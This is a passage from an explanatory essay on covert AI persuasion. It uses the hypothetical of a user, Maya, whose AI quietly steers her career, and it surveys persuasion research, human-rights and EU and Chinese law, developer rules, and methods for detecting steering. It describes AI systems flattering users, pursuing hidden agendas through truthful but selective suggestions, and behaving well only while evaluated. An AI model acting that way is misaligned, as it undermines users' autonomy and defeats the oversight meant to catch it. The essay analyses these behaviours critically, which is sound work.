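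AI systems also tend to tell users that they are right. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a March 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more, were more likely to come back for others, and often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Such a model might have encouraged Maya towards the theatre on Monday and medicine on Thursday, depending on how she felt, rather than steering her consistently towards either. Each time, it might have left her more certain than she had reason to be.

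In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) described long-running studies in which people came to want an AI's company more while enjoying it less. People therefore don't necessarily return to an AI because they enjoy it. Someone who judged by how often Maya opened the app could easily conclude that it was doing her good, even if it wasn't.

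### Does it work outside the laboratory?

Some researchers accept these results but doubt that they mean much for daily life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone in an experiment is the easy part. Researchers pay people to focus on a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to get their attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own results, since nobody knows how many people would choose to have long, fact-filled arguments about politics with a machine.

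The cost of reaching people reduces AI's advantage a good deal. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter won over, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving between a quarter and a half of the cost per voter would help a campaign, but it wouldn't give the campaign control over an electorate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that beats the best human persuaders in experiments. If that ability carried over to the real world, there should be signs of it by now, and Tadepalli finds none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but adds that this is surprisingly hard to know. Persuasion, broadly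 defined, includes building relationships, holding people's attention and changing what they find appealing, and short policy debates test little of this.

The AI Security Institute lists real attempts to influence people with AI. For example, extremists use it to expand their recruitment, and operatives use it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. The Institute acknowledges that these examples don't show how effective AI's influence is.

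The sceptics seem right about political campaigns so far, but their argument about attention applies much less to Maya. She opens the chat herself most evenings to ask about dinner, so nobody had to pay her to listen. People who write emails with an AI assistant are also already attentive, for reasons unrelated to what the AI might change in them.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment with real patients that supports both sides. Researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot, and only 17% of them used it, as Simon would expect. But patients with access were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. The doctors found them better informed and clearer in describing their symptoms, but less compliant. There was some evidence that using the chatbot once changed patients' behaviour even after they lost access to it.

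The researchers attribute the direction of these changes to the cautious safeguards that developers train into AI. Probably nobody intended the chatbot to make patients less compliant, and it may have benefited some of them by sparing them unnecessary treatment. But a design choice that the patients probably didn't know about still changed how they dealt with their doctors.

Tadepalli's point about missing evidence is also weaker for private decisions. If AI were swinging elections, analysts might find unexplained results in particular districts, because they have polls and past votes to compare them with. If a popular AI made its users slightly more likely to choose one career over another, no one could distinguish the change from the other influences on young people's careers. This difficulty is a reason not to be reassured by the lack of evidence, but it doesn't suggest that such an effect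 exists.

### A year with a much better predictor

Maya's AI talked to her most evenings for a year. The experiments were far shorter.

| Study | Contact with the AI | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One or two conversations of about 9 minutes | A month later |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation of 20 minutes | Two to three weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes | After the fifth conversation |
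| Sabour and colleagues | At least ten turns about each choice | Straight afterwards |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | A writing task | Straight afterwards |

None of these results can simply be scaled up to a year. In the five-day study, people's willingness to take advice rose by about 0.08 points a day. Three hundred evenings at that rate would add 24 points, more than any ordinary rating scale allows, so the rise must level off at some point. The study was too short to show when that happens, or whether people would come to rely on the AI for everything or get bored with it within a few months.

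The studies also asked people about the subject they had just discussed or written about. Maya and her AI never mentioned her career. A researcher who surveyed her each month about films, weekend trips and cooking would have found a satisfied user whose taste in food had improved slightly. To detect the AI's influence, the researcher would have had to think to ask about medicine and the theatre, and to compare her answers with those of similar people who had a different AI or none.

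The effect of a far more capable system is even harder to predict. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move people about 1.6 points further, and one with a hundred times as much about 3.2 points. Differences in later training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differing by 3.5 points. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options they had tested would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, though nearly 30% of its factual claims would be wrong.

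These estimates are for better versions of the same nine-minute argument. There may be a limit to how much even a perfect debater can change anyone's mind in that time, but a superintelligence could also influence people without ever raising the subject, as Maya's AI does.

Knowing the listener may have helped so little in 2025 because most people respond to much the same facts and arguments, which leaves little to gain from tailoring. If so, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over today's systems than Maya's case assumes. Or people may differ in what would move them, and the models couldn't work out how from a few personal details. Most attempts to predict individual lives have done poorly, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Researchers can't tell the two apart from present experiments, because nobody has yet tested a system that predicts individuals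 well.

Developers could learn more about the effects of their present systems by asking for volunteers and giving half of them the usual AI and the other half one that chooses at random between equally good suggestions. They could then compare the two groups' jobs, friendships and opinions over several years. Neither AI would need a hidden aim, and everyone would know they were in an experiment, unlike the members of Change My View.

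## What do law and developers' rules forbid?

Sunstein's right not to be manipulated is still only a proposal. But Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, already gives everyone a right to freedom of thought.

### A right that courts rarely use

The fullest official account of this right is *Freedom of thought* (2021) by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed explains that human rights lawyers separate a person's inner life from its outward expression. Governments may restrict speech or worship if the law provides for it and the restriction is necessary, for instance to protect public safety. They may never interfere with thought itself, even in a national emergency. The right is absolute in this sense, perhaps partly because a thought nobody acts on can't hurt anyone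 else.

Despite this status, courts have hardly developed the right to freedom of thought. The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the treaty, had considered it at most once by 2021. In two cases the Committee found that a government had violated freedom of expression and saw no need to consider freedom of thought as well. The European Court of Human Rights has also avoided the subject, although it has suggested that "thoughts" can include an intention to vote for a party or the choice of a child's name. More than a hundred national constitutions recognise the right, but international law doesn't define "thought".

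People long assumed that nobody could directly interfere with another person's thoughts. Cheong quotes the American judge Frank Murphy, who wrote in 1942 that even the most tyrannical government is "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Governments usually punish people for something they have said or done, so a more familiar right covers the case. The absolute status of freedom of thought may also discourage judges from using it. If a judge decides that an influence violates this freedom, no good purpose can excuse it. A friend who distracts a suicidal man by talking about football would be in the wrong if the distraction counted as a violation. Judges who want to avoid such results have a reason to define violations very narrowly.

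Shaheed's report describes three ways in which changing someone's thoughts might violate the right. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification acts directly on the brain, for example through drugs given without consent. Manipulation works through a person's psychological processes and takes control of them. He noted that a growing number of legal scholars think the right covers manipulation, and he listed four questions that could help to identify it:

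1. Did the person freely consent, knowing what she was agreeing to?
2. Would a reasonable person have been aware of the intended influence?
3. Did the influencer use greater power to promote one view and exclude others?
4. Did the influence do harm, or was it meant to?

Maya didn't consent to the AI's plan, no reasonable person would have guessed it from a stew recipe, and the AI could predict far better than she could. Only the fourth question, about harm, is in doubt. Shaheed reported that some commentators think harm makes manipulation worse but isn't essential to it. On their view, influence that undermines someone's rational decision-making can violate her freedom of thought even if the result is good. Shaheed's report comes closer than any other official text on the subject to recognising Maya's complaint.

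It wouldn't win her a case, though. Shaheed was offering guidance and said that his report didn't settle what the right covers. The treaty also binds governments, not companies, so Maya would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her from the developer. Governments do have duties to protect people's rights, but it is unclear what protecting this one requires. Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that states would use a duty to create good conditions for free thought as an excuse to control the media.

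### Should the law protect minds as it protects bodies?

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a human right to mental self-determination and a new crime of severely interfering with another person's mind. They argued that the law protects bodies and brains systematically but minds only in some cases. Someone who deliberately wrecks a woman's ability to make decisions may commit no offence if he never touches her, even though bruising her arm would be one.

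In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021), Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg examined three arguments for such a right. One starts from examples in which interfering with someone's mind seems wrong in itself. Another is that anyone who accepts a legal right to bodily integrity must, to be consistent, accept a similar right for the mind. The third is that new technology has made the right necessary. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already mentions mental integrity. Shaheed reports that some people read this as a right against "significant, non-consensual interference with one's mind", but that the relevant courts had not yet ruled on the point.

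The worry is that this would also cover ordinary speech. A street preacher who makes a convert changes the passer-by's mind about the most important questions in her life without her consent. Bodies are different because strangers seldom need to touch each other, whereas people can't converse without affecting what others think. Requiring the interference to be significant doesn't solve this problem, since the best arguments often have the largest effects.

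Bublitz and Merkel's solution was to distinguish direct interventions, which change how the mind works, from indirect ones, which give it something to process. They presume that influence is legitimate when people process it consciously and without coercion, though there are exceptions. That protects the preacher but does little for Maya, because she consciously watched every film. A right that protected her without restricting the preacher would have to depend on whether the influence was concealed, since a passer-by knows what the preacher wants and can walk away.

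Even a right limited to concealed influence could threaten speech that people value. Novelists don't always announce what they hope readers will feel, and a campaigner may write a children's book about a pig without mentioning vegetarianism. The covenant's drafters decided that its ban on coercion should not apply to "moral or intellectual persuasion". A court could protect most authors by considering only influence aimed at a particular person and adjusted to her reactions. That would include Maya's AI, which planned each evening around her, but not the campaigner's book, which is the same for every child.

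### The European ban, piece by piece

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament then pressed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

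The European Commission interprets the ban in its *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. To show a breach, a regulator must establish that someone sold, supplied or used the system, and that the system used a banned technique, materially distorted a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The regulator must also establish a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm.

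**The technique.** To be banned, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, but its general description also includes influence whose workings or effects the person is unaware of. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. No human has to intend this. The Commission accepts that a system may learn to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings, as the booking chatbot did. Incidental influence doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information.

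The distortion of behaviour must be substantial. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law, based on how a practice would affect a reasonably observant average person. But it lets regulators consider a particular individual when a system tailors its manipulation, which matters for Maya because the average person might have ignored the play. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, and a likely effect is enough.

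For the ban to apply, the system must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission considers a decision informed only if she understands her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. The last requirement is especially helpful to Maya, because she could have read widely about acting and medicine without understanding how the system might influence her.

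The ban applies only if the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it or to others. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the person was. According to *Recital 29*, part of the act's preamble, harm may build up over time and nobody needs to have intended it.

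| Part of the ban | Does Maya's case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Technique | Probably, as purposeful manipulation, because the AI chose its remarks for an effect it hid from her |
| Distortion | Arguably, since the AI had a large effect on a major choice, though each remark had a tiny one |
| Impaired decision | Arguably, because she didn't know the AI was affecting her choice, but she was undecided and might have joined anyway |
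| Significant harm | Probably not |

The ban therefore most likely doesn't protect Maya, because her case doesn't meet its harm requirement. She is happy in the theatre company and doesn't miss anything she gave up. A lawyer could argue that forty years of lower income is a lasting financial loss, since most doctors earn far more than most actors. But people choose to join theatre companies every year knowing what the work pays, so it would be strange to call joining one an injury. If the AI had steered her into medicine instead, the lawyer couldn't point even to lost income.

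One of the Commission's examples shows that undermining people's autonomy isn't enough to break the ban. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover this chatbot because the discomfort is temporary, the health benefits outweigh it and the chatbot has no hidden aim beyond promoting healthy habits. Its reasoning doesn't depend on whether the smokers agreed to subliminal treatment. Elsewhere the guidelines describe manipulation as covert influence that undermines autonomy, and they give consent an important role, so a benevolent AI could fit their description of manipulation and still be legal. Lawmakers had a reason to limit the ban to harmful influence, since companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators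 should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

The European Union amended the act in July 2026 but left this provision unchanged. The amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

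Maya might do better under older European laws that don't require significant harm. If the theatre company had paid the developer, the Saturday outing could be hidden advertising, which consumer law forbids. However, that law protects people's decisions as customers, and choosing a career isn't usually one of them. Data protection law may suit her case better, because it requires companies that collect personal data to tell people what they will use it for. Maya's AI used a year of remarks about films and dinners to predict how to change her career, and nobody told her the service would do this. She could complain even if she were delighted with the result, but her complaint would be about the use of her data, not the steering itself.

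### China's rules for humanlike AI

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued measures on humanlike AI services that people treat as companions. The measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins names emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that prompted them. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the banned conduct includes emotional manipulation that induces users to make unreasonable decisions.

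The measures might not apply to Maya's AI. According to Just Security, they cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style and sustain an emotional interaction over time. They exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. Maya chats with her AI most evenings, which could count as sustained emotional interaction, but she mostly asks it for recipes and films, so it could be exempt as a question-and-answer tool.

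Even if the measures did apply, Maya would have trouble showing that the AI had manipulated her emotions or that her decision was unreasonable. The AI never flattered her or made her feel guilty, and joining a theatre company she loves is not a foolish thing to do at 25. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an earlier draft also named algorithmic manipulation and misleading information. That draft would have helped her more, since "algorithmic manipulation" describes what happened to her quite well, but it was also concerned with unreasonable decisions, so she might still have lost.

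Both the European and the Chinese rules apply to influence that leads to a bad outcome. That is understandable, because a regulator can usually recognise a ruined life or an absurd purchase more easily than a hidden aim. But neither set of rules protects a person whose life was secretly directed by someone else and went well.

### What the developers promise

Some AI companies' own rules go further than the law. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should think and behave. Under it, Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses, pursue hidden agendas, or create false impressions through true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution also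 suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

These rules apply even when an AI says only true things, if it is steering someone towards a hidden aim. Under them, Maya's AI could have told her that it thought the theatre would suit her, but not spent a year arranging her weekends to steer her towards it. The protection is less clear when another business builds a product on Claude. The constitution lets such businesses restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not use it to manipulate users psychologically *against their own interests*. A theatre company might claim that it was acting in Maya's interests. The general rule against hidden agendas should still forbid this, since it applies whether or not the agenda is good for her.

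OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document for its own models. The December 2025 version forbids a model to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. Another rule bars models from adopting goals beyond those that their instructions and the Model Spec give them. An AI that had developed its own preference for Maya's career would break both rules. They apply less obviously to an AI that pursues a customer's agenda on instruction, because that agenda isn't the model's own. OpenAI also prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, which would probably cover a campaign to recruit thousands of actors. A court might need to decide whether it also covers one small theatre's attempt to influence Maya.

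Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of capability at which the company must consider extra safeguards, but contains little about how a model should treat the person it is talking to. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing harm on a severe scale. Truthful steering could count, since the definition doesn't require lies. But Maya's case falls far below the threshold because only one person was affected and she came to no obvious harm. OpenAI had done the opposite in April 2025, removing persuasion as a category from its own framework for catastrophic risks and leaving it to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

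The companies mostly check their own compliance. They test models before release, publish some of the results and sometimes invite outsiders to run tests. They also decide what the tests measure and what to do about a bad result. The constitution and the Model Spec describe how two of the companies want their models to behave, and both accept that training may not fully achieve this. Google DeepMind's framework tests whether a model *could* manipulate people on a large scale, so a less capable model could pass and still have a hidden aim. The simplest tests check for lies, flattery and pressure, and Maya's AI would pass them all without cheating.

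A published rule still has some legal value. A company that attracts users by promising that its AI has no hidden agenda, when it knows this is false, may be misleading consumers. Maya could then complain that the company had broken its word, which a court would probably find easier to understand than a complaint about her autonomy. But she couldn't make that complaint against a company that had promised nothing, and any company can rewrite its promises.

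### Proving it when every message is fine

All these rules depend on somebody noticing a breach. In the European Union, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national regulator, but Maya has no grounds. If she asked for a copy of her data and reread every conversation, she would find a year of good suggestions. *Situating Vulnerability* notes that two systems can do the same harm, one in warm language and the other in businesslike language. The paper suggests looking for signs in the relationship, such as a user handing over important decisions, repeatedly seeking confirmation or talking about the AI as their only companion. These signs would identify some people at risk, but Maya showed none of them.

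An inspector could start by counting what the AI recommended. Suppose 5% of the films it suggests to users like Maya are about actors, but 12 of the last 100 it suggested to her were. If the AI had picked each film independently at the 5% rate, she would get 12 or more only about once in 230 times. This might convince an inspector who already suspected a plan to get her into the theatre. But if the AI has a million such users and no plan for any of them, more than 4,000 will have at least 12 films about actors among their last 100. An inspector who searches for every possible aim, such as acting, vegetarianism or moving abroad, will find many more innocent patterns that look suspicious.

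An innocent explanation for Maya's list is also possible. She may like films about actors, and a good recommender would suggest more of them. No one can tell from the messages alone whether the AI was following her taste or shaping it, since both would produce the same list. For the same reason, an honest developer could find it hard to prove that its AI wasn't shaping her taste.

To tell these apart, an inspector would need to run the AI and change one fact at a time. They could give it a copy of Maya's history and ask for a film, then ask again after adding that she has already signed a permanent contract with the theatre company. An AI that follows her taste should still suggest much the same films. One that was trying to get her into the theatre would have no more reason to choose films for that purpose, so its suggestions might drift back towards westerns and comedies. The inspector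 could make the same change before asking about towns and dinners. If the theatre disappeared from all three sets of suggestions once her career was settled, her taste in films would be hard to accept as the explanation.

This puts Ward and colleagues' test of intention into practice. The test needs many repetitions, because an AI may answer the same question differently each time. It could miss an aim that the inspector hadn't thought of, or an AI that aimed to keep Maya in the theatre as well as get her to join. A capable system might also recognise the test. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that learns to tell when someone is evaluating it, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes its earlier behaviour. Inspectors would have to make their requests look like the ones Maya makes on an ordinary evening. Ideally, they would also test the version she used, since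 the developer may have changed the system by the time anybody complains.

Records from inside the company could reveal more. The most useful would be:

- the goals and scores that the developer used in training, including any payment linked to what users later did
- the suggestions that the AI considered and rejected, with any predictions it made about their effects
- what the AI stored about Maya, and whether it used information about her career when she had asked only about dinner
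- the exact version of the system that answered her, so that inspectors could run it again.

If records showed that the AI had compared twelve towns by their predicted effect on Maya's career, they would nearly prove her case. But many systems would leave no such records. A model trained to produce whatever earned a high score might have picked the right town without writing down a reason, and any explanation it gave afterwards could be wrong. A law requiring companies to keep records would therefore help most against planned steering, while inspectors would have to rely more on experiments for steering that emerged in training.

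*Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* calls for independent bodies with members from several disciplines, and for audits that run while systems are in use. Cheong thinks eliminating AI manipulation is unrealistic. She proposes review boards like those that approve experiments on people, and professional ethics rules for AI developers like those binding doctors and lawyers. A review board could have stopped the Reddit experiment before it began. Professional rules could give an engineer who noticed a strange pattern in Maya's records a duty to report it, and some protection for doing so.

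Close inspection would intrude on the people it is meant to protect. Maya's evening chats are private, and she might dislike a stranger reading them nearly as much as she would dislike the steering. Regulators could avoid much of this intrusion by testing the AI on simulated users and reading real conversations only with permission. But tests on simulated users can't show how the AI affects a person's life, such as whether she joins a theatre company, so regulators would also need long studies of volunteers.

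Maya can do very little of this herself. She could ask the AI about its aims, or occasionally give another company's AI the same request, without her history, and see whether it ever suggests a town with a theatre. But she would have to suspect something before she thought of doing either.
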